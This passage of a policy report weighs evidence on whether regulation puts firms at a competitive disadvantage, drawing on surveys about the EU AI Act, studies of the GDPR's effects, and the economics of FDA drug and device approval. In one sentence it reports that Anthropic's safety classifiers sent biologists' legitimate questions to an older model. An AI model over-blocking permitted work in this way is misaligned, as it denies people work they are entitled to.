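Interviewees who saw compliance as an advantage mostly meant an advantage for large suppliers. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, said that Adobe and Microsoft offered a solid basis while smaller software vendors had major deficits. Tiplu reported tenders that asked suppliers to promise that a product meets all present and future legal requirements, even when the product only helps doctors write letters. A small supplier takes a bigger risk than Microsoft when it signs such a promise. In the earlier interviews by Kilian and colleagues, established health and legal technology companies hoped regulation would increase customers' trust, while younger firms feared it would hinder innovation.

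Civil society groups disputed this framing. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, said that companies had helped cause the delays they now cited as a reason to reopen the law. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, objected that people were predicting harm to innovation before anyone knew how the provisions would work.

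### Regulation among other obstacles

Surveys that ask only about regulation tend to find that about half of respondents are unhappy with it. A survey by the consultancy Deloitte found that 52.3 percent of respondents feared the AI Act would restrict their opportunities to innovate, while 18.5 percent expected it to help. The App Association cites a 2024 survey of 3,000 founders and investors by the venture capital firm Atomico, in which 53 percent were dissatisfied with the AI Act and 60 percent with the GDPR. These answers measure opinion and cannot show whether a firm would have acted differently without the law.

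Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, lets firms choose among many obstacles to using AI. Its *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, reports that 11.1 percent had considered using it. Since that is lower than the share of users, it presumably covers only firms that considered AI but did not adopt it. The last column below converts these firms' reasons for not adopting AI into shares of all firms.

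| Reason for not using AI | Share of firms that had considered it | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 6.0% |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 5.9% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.8% | 2.0% |

Legal worries rank second and third among firms' reasons for not using AI, behind only skills, so firms themselves have these worries, not just lobbyists. But they kept at most about one firm in nine from using AI, and nearly seven in ten firms had neither used AI nor considered it. Adoption also varies widely under the same law, from 42 percent in Denmark to 9 percent in Greece.

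The answers to Eurostat's question do not measure the cost of complying. The question is about using AI, but most of the costly duties fall on companies that build it. "Unclear legal consequences" may also refer to copyright or liability for mistakes, and clear guidance could remove the uncertainty without removing any duties.

Developers and other specialists report a similar mix of barriers. The market analysis *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* (Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues, 2025) lists skills shortages, fragmented data, compliance costs and scarce investment. It cites a 2024 survey of EU financial firms in which 78 percent of managers saw deficiencies in their teams' ability to integrate generative AI. Skills shortages were widespread even at banks and insurers, which are among the most heavily regulated companies in Europe.

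### Which duties firms find hard

Firms' accounts of their own work are more reliable than their predictions about the future of European industry. The start-ups in the 2022 survey found data governance and risk management hardest, followed by accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation seemed manageable to them. Their ranking is more credible because they did not rate everything as difficult.

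This ranking differs from the cost model by Renda and colleagues, in which training data was the cheapest of the five requirements and human oversight the second most expensive. A difficult requirement isn't necessarily expensive, but start-ups found training data among the hardest to meet, so it probably takes more than the 86 hours assumed in the model.

Documentation ranked higher among firms' compliance burdens in 2025 than in 2022. In the Bertelsmann interviews, companies consistently named it as one of the heaviest. The start-ups in 2022 had in mind one set of documents for one product, whereas many of the Bertelsmann interviewees already kept files under banking, medical or machinery law and objected to keeping another set. Jungheinrich said it would rather register a system than maintain the 20 or 50 documents it expected to need.

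Companies told Kilian and colleagues that they did not know what evidence of bias testing or robustness an assessor would accept. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told the Bertelsmann researchers that a firm may need data on ethnicity or health to check that its system does not discriminate, but that the GDPR restricts the use of such data. Legal technology firms faced a conflict between the duty to keep logs and lawyers' duty of secrecy, which differs from country to country.

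Kilian and colleagues also found that firms would have about six months between the publication of the standards and the start of the high-risk duties, but needed at least twelve. Growth-stage start-ups had begun preparing in mid-2023, but younger ones could not plan without timelines and guidance. The 2026 postponement has since given firms more time.

Few small firms help write the standards that will settle these questions. Most of those interviewed took part rarely or irregularly because they lacked staff and knowledge, and several thought the process favoured large corporations. One manufacturer said it could document how it had built its system but did not know which methods for validating the system's performance would be acceptable. An agreed test method would solve that problem without removing the duty.

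## What the GDPR did to firms

Surveys and cost models mostly describe a rule before it takes effect. Economists can study what a rule did to firms only after it has been in force for years. In digital markets, they have learned most from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data law that the EU adopted in April 2016 and has enforced since 25 May 2018.

Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract with the person. It must keep the data secure, record what it does with them, report breaches, and respond when people ask to see, correct or delete their data. Fines can reach 4 percent of yearly worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,730 published fines totaling more than €3 billion. Meta received the largest,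 €1.2 billion, but a quarter were under €2,000.

The GDPR suits a difference-in-differences study because it has a sharp starting date and does not cover some firms. Firms had two years' notice, but only 10 percent expected to comply before May 2018, according to a survey cited by Demirer and colleagues. The law covers every firm established in the EU and every foreign firm that serves people there. It does not cover an American firm with only American customers and staff, so researchers can use such firms to estimate roughly what would have happened in Europe without the law.

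### Venture capital deals

The most quoted study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), used start-up financing data from Crunchbase and VentureXpert for January 2014 to April 2019, which included almost a year under the law. According to the journal's publisher, INFORMS, in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the monthly number of venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. The fall was about 31 percent for the ventures that depend most on data, 30.3 percent for those up to three years old and 34 percent for early-stage deals.

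Deals for firms that sell to consumers, which hold the most personal data, had already dropped significantly between the law's adoption and its start, while deals for firms that sell to other businesses dropped only after May 2018. A general slowdown in European investment would not obviously produce that order, so the timing is better evidence of the law's influence than the average is.

The 26 percent fall is relative to American deals, so European start-ups did not necessarily close a quarter fewer deals than before. If European deals had stayed at 100 a month while American ones rose from 100 to 135, the relative fall would also be 26 percent. An American boom is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because Jia, Jin and Wagman found much the same when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States.

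The figure has changed as it has been repeated. The first draft of the study appeared in November 2018, six months after the law took effect. Citing that draft, ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) reported that the number of deals had fallen by 18 percent and invested capital by more than half. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) stated that venture investment had fallen by 26 percent relative to the United States since the law. That number matches the fall in the number of deals in the published study, whose data ended in April 2019 and could not show a lasting fall in the amount invested. ITIF added that the gap in venture investment between the two regions totaled $1.21 trillion from 2015 to 2024, but more than three of those ten years came before enforcement began.

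A later study asked which investors had pulled back. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, extended the data to the end of 2019 and separated deals by the home of the lead investor:

| Lead investor in EU deals | Change in number of deals | Change in amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| American | −20.63% | −13.15% |
| European | −12.98%, not significant | −4.50%, not significant |

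Joint deals between American and European investors became about 37 percent more likely, mostly because Americans joined rounds that Europeans led. An American fund presumably finds it harder than a local one to judge whether a Spanish start-up handles data lawfully, and a local partner can make that judgment for the fund.

In the current version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) use a triple-difference design, which compares industries that rely heavily on data with industries that do not, in both regions, before and after the law. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups alike, such as changes in exchange rates or in general sentiment about Europe. In the exposed European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the others. This estimate is more credible than the earlier ones, but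 it covers only one kind of round, and European start-ups could have replaced part of the lost money with local funding.

Start-ups could not easily replace all of the lost investment. Jia and colleagues count 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion in the United States and 11 in the EU, so a start-up that needs a very large round often needs an American investor. None of these studies followed the start-ups themselves, so we don't know whether a company that failed to close a deal in 2018 closed one in 2020, found a bank loan or shut down.

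### Apps on Google Play

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to about 1.9 million a year later. About 600,000 apps left in the second quarter of 2018, when the law took effect, compared with about 100,000 in a normal quarter. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent.

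Janßen and colleagues had no control group, but they compared apps from EU developers with apps from Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, whose languages and cultures are distant from Europe's. In the year after the law, 42.1 percent of the EU apps disappeared, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent in the other six places. The similar rates mean that either the law pushed out apps worldwide or something else caused the exits.

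Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), point to Google's own cleanup of its app store as another explanation for the loss of apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it then removed apps that their developers had not updated. It had not done a cleanup on that scale in ten years. The store lost about 116,000 apps on a single day at the end of March 2018 and half a million by the end of April, before the GDPR applied. Another 750,000 disappeared between 19 May and October. Apple, which had always removed old apps, lost about a tenth of the apps in its store after the law applied, but it had been losing apps at a similar pace before.

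The early losses also fit poorly with the study's theory. Janßen and colleagues reason that the owner of an existing app has no reason to withdraw it until the law starts, yet about 40 percent of the decline that Kollnig and Binns describe came earlier. Quarterly data cannot separate losses in April from losses in June. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's own policies and concluded that Google made its changes too early or too late to matter, but they do not discuss the clean-up of outdated apps.

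Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were more likely to leave within a quarter than other apps (29.7 percent compared with 15.6 percent). The GDPR could explain this difference, but so could Google's separate campaign against apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

The removed apps together had only about 3.3 percent of total usage, so their departure did little harm to consumers and the app business. The fall in new apps matters more. About 44 percent fewer new apps reached 10,000 installations after the law and 40 percent fewer reached 100,000, so the missing apps would have included popular ones. Janßen and colleagues concluded that developers can hardly predict which apps will succeed, and that a rule that deters half of all attempts also deters nearly half of the successes.

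The evidence on new apps is also stronger because Google's clean-up cannot explain the whole fall. New apps on Apple's store fell by about half too, from some 200,000 a quarter. However, the fall began before May 2018 on both stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, but a crowded market would have produced the same decline. The estimate that the GDPR will eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32 percent assumes that the law caused the entire 47.2 percent fall in new apps.

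More direct evidence comes from a small survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues conducted in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The developers themselves attributed these effects to the law, and the survey missed anyone who had left the business.

If the GDPR did drive out apps, it drove out European and foreign ones at similar rates, because its duties depend on where users are. The app data therefore show little sign of a gap between European and foreign developers. They fit better with a gap between apps already on the store and apps that had not yet launched.

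### Website suppliers and market concentration

Most websites load small programs from outside suppliers to count visitors, show advertisements or connect to social networks. *Privacy & Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used fewer of these suppliers after the GDPR and that the market became more concentrated. According to Janßen and colleagues, the fall in the number of suppliers was temporary.

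Concentration is closer to a competitive gap than most of the outcomes economists have measured. They usually calculate it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squared market shares of all firms. Suppose four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

If websites drop the smallest supplier and the other three keep their relative positions, the shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent and the index rises 19 percent to about 3,580. The market leader's share rises even if it gains no customers. A website that wants to reduce its legal risk has a reason to drop the supplier it knows least, so a rule can favour the largest suppliers even if it never mentions firm size.

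A competitive gap has to last, though, so a rise in concentration that disappears when websites return to their old suppliers doesn't count as one. It could still permanently harm a small supplier that ran out of cash in the meantime.

Other studies of online business had mixed results. Demirer and colleagues list research that found fewer website visits and lower online sales, but also a study by Guy Aridor and colleagues that found the remaining consumers' data became more valuable to advertisers. Ran Zhuo and colleagues found no short-term effect on agreements between networks to connect to each other.

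### The 20 percent rise in the cost of data

Demirer and colleagues studied what firms did with their data, using 2015 to 2021 records from one of the largest cloud computing companies. The records show how many gigabytes each customer stored and how many hours of computing it used each month. The researchers compared about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones, matched by industry and earlier cloud use. The main comparison ends in March 2020 to keep the pandemic from distorting it.

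Relative to American firms and the earlier trend, European firms stored 12.9 percent less data in the first year after the law and 25.7 percent less in the second. Their computing fell by 15.4 percent over two years. (These are differences in logarithms, so the exact falls are slightly smaller, about 23 percent for storage and 14 percent for computing.) Storage fell most among manufacturers, by 40.4 percent, and least among service firms, by 18 percent. European firms may have added data more slowly than American firms rather than deleted any.

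From these changes the researchers inferred a cost. They treated the GDPR as if it were a tax on stored data:

cost of data to the firm = price paid to the cloud company × (1 + λ)

Here λ is the total cost the law adds to each unit of data, including security, record-keeping, customer requests and the risk of fines. Firms aren't billed for this cost, so the researchers estimated it from the mix of data and computing that firms chose, reasoning that a firm uses less data per hour of computing when data become more expensive.

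The size of λ depends on how easily firms can substitute between data and computing, measured as an elasticity. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.44 for European software firms before the law, which means that these firms can hardly substitute at all. If such a firm uses 10 percent less data per hour of computing, its perceived cost of data must have risen by about 27 percent. With an elasticity of 0.8, the same change would imply a rise of only 14 percent. The average rise across all firms was 22.4 percent in the latest version of the paper, from February 2026, compared with 20 percent in the first version, from February 2024.

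Draghi made that earlier figure famous. As Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports, he criticised the GDPR for raising data costs for European companies by 20 percent relative to American ones. He quoted the finding correctly. But a firm's data are a small part of its costs, and the rest of the paper shows how small:

| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
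| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of data and computing together | 5.32% | 3.28% | 2.47% |
| Data and computing as a share of production cost | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in production cost | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Data account for 23 percent of what firms spend on data and computing together, so a rise of about a fifth in the cost of data raises the combined cost by an average of 3.9 percent. The percentage rise in total costs is smaller still, because firms also pay for wages, buildings, materials and other expenses. A software company with €1 million in yearly costs spends about €118,000 on data and computing. A rise of 5.32 percent in that spending adds a little over €6,000, or 0.6 percent of its total costs.

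The last step is the least certain, because Demirer and colleagues took the share of data and computing from industry surveys. With other plausible values, the result for software ranges from 0.29 to 1.57 percent, still far below 20 percent. Across whole industries, the central estimates add up to €18.1 billion a year. Services account for €12.5 billion of that, because the sector is very large even though the percentage is small.

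A 0.62 percent rise in costs can still hurt a firm. A software firm with €10 million in revenue and €9 million in costs would pay about €56,000 more, losing 5.6 percent of its €1 million profit if it could not raise its prices. Its ability to raise them depends on its rivals, and those that sell to the same European customers must also comply with the GDPR.

Studies of company accounts can find much larger effects than studies of production costs without contradicting them, because profits reflect lost sales and legal fees as well as the cost of data. Profits therefore come closer to measuring the whole burden. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2024), by Carl Frey and Giorgio Presidente, uses the accounts of companies in many countries. Profits also reflect everything else that happened to a company in those years, so the comparison group matters more.

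### What the 0.6 percent leaves out

Demirer and colleagues counted only costs that grow with the amount of data. Their 0.62 percent figure therefore excludes the salary of a data protection officer, which is roughly the same whether the firm holds one terabyte or a hundred, and the fees of the lawyers who rewrote contracts in 2018.

Surveys suggest that these fixed costs were large. Demirer and colleagues cite estimates of total compliance costs from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest companies. For a software company with $20 million in yearly costs, the 0.62 percent would be $124,000, about a fourteenth of $1.7 million. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the surveys mix one-off and yearly spending and include work that firms would have done anyway. Survey averages also range from $3 million to $13.2 million, depending on which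 firms answered. Consultancies that sell compliance services produced some of these surveys, including the Accenture survey behind the $70 million figure.

The GDPR raised a typical firm's costs by less than 20 percent, but probably by more than 0.1 to 0.6 percent, especially if the firm was small.

The GDPR also raised the cost of data by a larger percentage for small firms. Demirer and colleagues found that it rose about 29 percent for the fifth of firms with the fewest employees and 14 percent for the fifth with the most. Large firms may already have had security staff and good records, so each extra gigabyte cost them less to protect. This is the clearest evidence in the GDPR research that the burden shrinks with firm size. Fixed compliance costs add to the gap because they are larger relative to a small firm's size.

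### How far the comparisons hold

The GDPR applies to foreign firms with European customers, so many firms outside Europe are partly covered. To account for this, Demirer and colleagues classified firms by where they stored their data before the law. They used firms with servers only in the United States as the control group and excluded firms with servers on both continents. This method assigns 98 percent of firms to the region of their headquarters. Some of the American firms probably still had a few European customers. If those firms also cut their data, the estimated effect on European firms is too small.

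The study excludes firms with servers on both continents, so it cannot measure what the GDPR did to multinationals, which could move data from one region to the other. Demirer and colleagues think the effect on these firms was smaller than average because they tend to be large.

Comparing Europe with the United States can also overstate Europe's loss. If Europe has 100 venture deals a month and the United States has 400, and the law moves ten deals from Europe to America, Europe loses 10 percent of its deals. Relative to America, though, its deals fall 12 percent, because the control group has grown to 410. The 12 percent figure exaggerates how much Europe lost, but it correctly measures how far Europe fell behind, because a rival's gain is part of a competitive gap.

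Some effects faded over time, while others grew or persisted. The effect on venture deals was smaller in the second six months than in the first, and website suppliers recovered. But the gap in data storage doubled in the second year, and Demirer and colleagues extended their data and found that it levelled off only in late 2020 and early 2021. New apps stayed scarce, at about 60,000 a quarter on Google Play in 2020.

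A plausible reason for the difference is that investors and website owners were reacting partly to uncertainty, which falls once regulators have issued guidance and the first fines, while the cost of protecting each gigabyte remains. Researchers can't use these methods to follow the effect of that cost for long, because the pandemic and California's privacy law both arrived in early 2020 and changed what the American firms were doing.

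A fall in data is also hard to interpret. The GDPR requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need, so a firm that stores less may only be complying. Some of the lost data may have been worthless. Demirer and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because firms also reduced their computing, which they would not have done if they had only deleted unused files. But their records don't include sales, so they cannot show that the firms produced less. Studies of website traffic have a related problem. Where visitors can refuse to be counted, recorded visits may drop because fewer people came or only because some visitors refused.

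| Study | Compared | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia, Jin and Wagman | EU and US ventures, 2014 to April 2019 | 26.1% fewer deals | Under a year of enforcement |
| Jin and colleagues | More and less data-reliant industries, EU and US, 2014 to 2019 | 19.2% fewer rounds with US and no EU investors | Covers one type of round |
| Janßen and colleagues | Apps before and after, 2016 to 2019 | 47.2% fewer new apps | No control group |
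| Demirer and colleagues | EU and US cloud customers, 2015 to March 2020 | Data cost up 22.4%, production cost up 0.1 to 0.6% | Leaves out fixed costs and multinationals |

### What carries over to AI safety rules

The GDPR's burden on small firms should carry over to the AI Act, where it may be heavier. Part of the GDPR's cost grows with the amount of data a firm holds, so a firm with little data pays less, whereas the Act's technical file and quality management system are largely fixed costs. The GDPR results on new ventures and new apps are what one would expect from fixed costs, but neither study measured those costs directly. The Act also has concessions for small firms, which lessen the difference.

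The AI Act should also create uncertainty, as the GDPR did. The GDPR requires firms to take "appropriate" security measures but leaves them to work out what that means. Jia and colleagues noted that young firms may rely on the compliance strategies of larger platforms, many of which announced their plans only around the date the GDPR began to apply. Start-ups that build on another company's AI model are in a similar position, and the technical standards that would specify what they need to do are late. If uncertainty caused much of the early fall in venture deals after the GDPR, some of the AI Act's effect on venture investment should fade as standards and guidance appear.

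The 20 percent figure does not carry over to AI safety rules. The GDPR makes data more expensive, so firms use less of it. Safety rules mostly add tests, records and checks to each product, and a company that writes a technical file for its hiring software will not use less data or computing as a result. Some of the AI Act's requirements do affect inputs, such as those on the quality of training data, but they apply only to high-risk systems, while the GDPR also covers ordinary customer lists.

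This difference also affects how researchers can look for harm. Demirer and colleagues found a large response because the law affected cloud use, which the cloud company meters every month. A fixed cost affects whether a firm launches a product at all, and a firm that never launches has no storage bill to compare. A study of cloud records after the high-risk duties begin could therefore find no effect even if start-ups were giving up on medical or hiring software.

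The GDPR also reduced some firms' income. In the survey of German developers, 38 percent of those who earned money from advertising reported lower revenue after they adapted to the law, as did almost all who sold data. Testing an AI model does not reduce what its developer can charge for it, but safeguards sometimes do, as when Anthropic's classifiers sent biologists' questions to an older model. Developers can address this by making safeguards more precise, while advertisers cannot easily make up for a visitor's missing consent.

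Scale is another reason for caution, because the GDPR applies to more than 20 million firms, while the Commission expects at most a few thousand companies to develop high-risk AI. A comparison of all European technology firms with all American ones would show little of the effect of a rule that covers so few. The triple-difference design of Jin and colleagues suits the AI Act better. Researchers could compare developers of hiring, credit or education software with developers of unregulated AI products, in Europe and elsewhere, and see whether the first group lost ground only in Europe.

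A study of the AI Act's effects would have to start its comparison early. Deals for consumer ventures fell between the GDPR's adoption and its enforcement two years later, before firms could be fined under it. The AI Act became law in August 2024, so investors and founders have had more than two years to react to high-risk duties that begin in December 2027. Using the months just before that date as the baseline would treat a market that had already adjusted as unaffected by the law.

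## What drug and medical device approval did to firms

A company can launch a product under the GDPR before answering to the regulator, but it may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective for its intended use. This makes drug approval the strictest common form of testing before sale.

A drug company first studies a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials check safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials usually enrol hundreds or thousands of patients. Then the FDA reviews the results. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the review takes about 16 months on average and that only 8.5 percent of candidates get from the laboratory to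 approval. The drug industry is therefore where checks before sale should be most likely to create competitive gaps.

### What a drug costs and what the regulator adds

The best-known estimate of the cost of a new drug is $2.6 billion. It comes from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, who used confidential spending data on 106 products from ten large companies. To include failures, they divided the average cost of each phase by the chance that a drug entering it would eventually win approval:

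expected cost = average cost of the phase / chance of approval from that phase

A drug in phase 1 cost $25.3 million on average and had an 11.83 percent chance of approval, so each approved drug carries about $214 million of phase 1 spending. Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, retraced the other steps:

| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Trials of one drug through all three phases | $339 million |
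| Adding trials of drugs that failed | $965 million |
| Adding laboratory and animal work | $1,395 million |
| Adding the cost of capital | $2,558 million |
| Adding research after approval | $2,870 million |

The trials of the successful drug make up 13 percent of the $2,558 million, and the cost of capital makes up 45 percent. The cost of capital is what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, which DiMasi and colleagues set at 10.5 percent a year above inflation. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* uses 8.1 percent, at which the same dollar counts as $2.18.

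Love mainly objected to how DiMasi and colleagues handled the laboratory work. They had no project-level data on it and assumed it made up 30.8 percent of spending, even when a government had paid for a drug's early research.

Other data give lower totals. Wouters, McKee and Luyten, in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed*, searched companies' stock market filings and found usable figures for 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018, mostly from smaller firms. After a correction, their mean cost per drug was $1,559 million and their median $1,142 million, including failures and the cost of capital. Sertkaya and colleagues used trial contracts to estimate a cost of $172.7 million for one successful drug, $515.8 million with failures, and $879.3 million with both failures and the cost of capital.

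All of these are costs of developing a drug, and a company with no regulator would still have to find a molecule and learn whether it worked. The cost of pivotal trials, which the FDA relies on for proof of benefit, is closer to a compliance cost. In *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials*, Moore, Heyward and colleagues estimated this cost for 101 drugs approved from 2015 to 2017, using software that drug companies use to price trials. The median was $48 million per drug.

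That figure leaves out failed drugs, the design and monitoring of the trials, and the medicine itself. Scaling it up for phase 3 failures, using the ratio from DiMasi and colleagues' method, raises it to about $86 million, still far below their average of $255 million for phase 3 alone. At the industry figure of $36,500 per patient that Love cites, $255 million would pay for about 7,000 patients. The pivotal trials in Moore and colleagues' sample enrolled about 1,550 patients per drug. Large companies may run bigger programmes, and some phase 3 trials are not pivotal, but the gap is wide enough to justify Love's request that DiMasi and colleagues publish their patient numbers.

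Even the $48 million is not all due to the FDA, because insurers, hospitals and foreign regulators would ask for much of the same evidence. Moore and colleagues' data can be used to estimate the cost of one FDA requirement, that a second trial usually confirm the first. The 45 drugs approved on a single trial had a median cost of $28 million, and the 29 that needed two had a median of $45 million. The drugs excused from a second trial probably differed in other ways, so the $17 million difference is only a rough guide.

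The delay from the FDA's review costs companies more than the review's direct expenses. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate those expenses at $2.6 million, roughly the application fee at the time. But at their 11 percent cost of capital, a company that has already spent about $475 million, including on failures, gives up about $76 million in returns over a 16-month review, and it loses sales as well.

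The cost of failed drugs is the hardest to attribute to regulation. When a phase 3 trial shows that a drug does not work, the company loses its investment, and without a rule on effectiveness it might have sold the drug anyway. The lost sales are a cost of regulation for the company, but preventing sales of ineffective drugs is how the rule benefits patients.

### The 1962 amendments

From 1938, American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had a limited time to object. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required proof of effectiveness, put human trials under FDA control and removed the time limit. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experimental use.

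Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs built on a compound nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, he fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted 41 a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

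Peltzman used expert opinion to check whether the drop in new drugs had only kept out useless ones. The American Medical Association's reviewers had doubts about 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960–62, on his deliberately harsh reading, and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The share of doubtful drugs fell, but he calculated that the money saved on poor drugs was much smaller than the value of the good drugs that never appeared. He put the net harm to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases, or $250 million to $500 million a year.

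Peltzman concluded that the amendments were very expensive but had little effect on the industry's profits, writing that they "have not hurt drug producers". Every seller in the American market had to follow the same rule, and firms with established drugs faced fewer new competitors. He estimated that weaker price competition cost consumers about $50 million a year.

The weak point is attributing the whole shortfall to the law. Peltzman's estimate of regulation's effect also includes the effects of any other change after 1962 that his model left out. Doctors and companies may have grown more cautious after thalidomide whatever Congress did. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. New methods of detecting side effects made testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted them anyway to avoid lawsuits. The number of new drugs had also already fallen from 63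 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, a drop that Peltzman's model attributed to market conditions.

In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison. British companies faced the same science and the same thalidomide scare, which had hit Britain directly. But Britain had only begun to review drugs for safety before sale in 1963 and did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The researchers measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending, setting 1966–70 at 100:

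| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

From 1960–61 to 1966–70, research productivity fell 5.9-fold in the United States and 2.8-fold in Britain, which suggests that something specific to America roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Regressions gave a similar result. Assuming that American productivity would otherwise have fallen as fast as Britain's, regulation multiplied the cost per drug by an estimated 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. By this estimate, a large part of the rise would have happened without the amendments.

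The comparison could be off in either direction. British companies developed many drugs with American buyers in mind, so the American law probably raised their costs too, which would make the true effect larger than estimated. The British series also has only two years before 1962, and if those were unusually good, they would distort every later comparison. The model also treats all of 1962 as regulated, although the amendments passed late that year.

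Longer records show that costs were rising anyway. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of newer testing methods, the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted research dollar has halved about every nine years since 1950. At that pace, productivity would have fallen about 1.8-fold between 1960–61 and 1966–70. It fell faster than that in both countries, and much faster in the United States, which is consistent with the law speeding up a decline that had already begun.

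### The drug lag and user fees

In 1972 the pharmacologist William Wardell compared American and British drug launches and gave critics the term "drug lag". By his figures, which Peltzman quotes, in 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one, but in 1966–71 it introduced only 0.52. Grabowski and colleagues found that American companies increasingly launched their own discoveries in Britain first, or only there.

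That gave American companies a partial way out. They could earn money abroad while they waited for approval at home, though legal barriers to exporting drugs still under FDA review slowed the shift. American patients had no such option, and the critics' case has mostly been about them. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) compares drug introductions before and after 1962, America with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with uses that doctors choose without FDA approval. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who blame the amendments for "six decades of lost lives". Even if they are right about patients, a delay that every company faces in the same market does not put one company behind another.

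The lag later reversed, even though Congress kept the effectiveness rule. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA a fee with each application, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to target dates. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in a 2012 comparison of regulators that the FDA reviewed drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts from 2001 to 2010. Nearly two-thirds of the new drugs approved in both America and Europe reached America first.

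Companies gained from paying user fees. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, each month cut from a review saves $4 million to $5 million in capital costs, more than the whole fee. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the user fee laws raised producers' gains by $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers' by $7 billion to $20 billion. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline more often had safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

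Easier approval can also bring in competitors. *Peltzman Revisited* examines the 2017 renewal of a similar fee scheme for generic drugs, the cheaper copies that companies may sell once patents expire. Lower regulatory barriers came with significantly more entry and lower prices. In the paper's model, easier entry for copies also discourages the development of new drugs, but consumers gain more from the competition than they lose. The evidence linking the renewal to the increase in entry is mainly its timing.

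### Approval of medical devices

Medical devices resemble AI products more closely than drugs do. Manufacturers revise them often, many of the firms are small, and some devices are software. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices need no review before sale. Manufacturers of class II devices usually only have to show that the device is equivalent to one already on the market. Most class III devices, such as implantable defibrillators, need clinical evidence and full approval.

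In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first class III medical device of a new type spent 34 percent longer in approval than the next entrant, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimated the cost of that delay at more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, that pioneers were approved faster.

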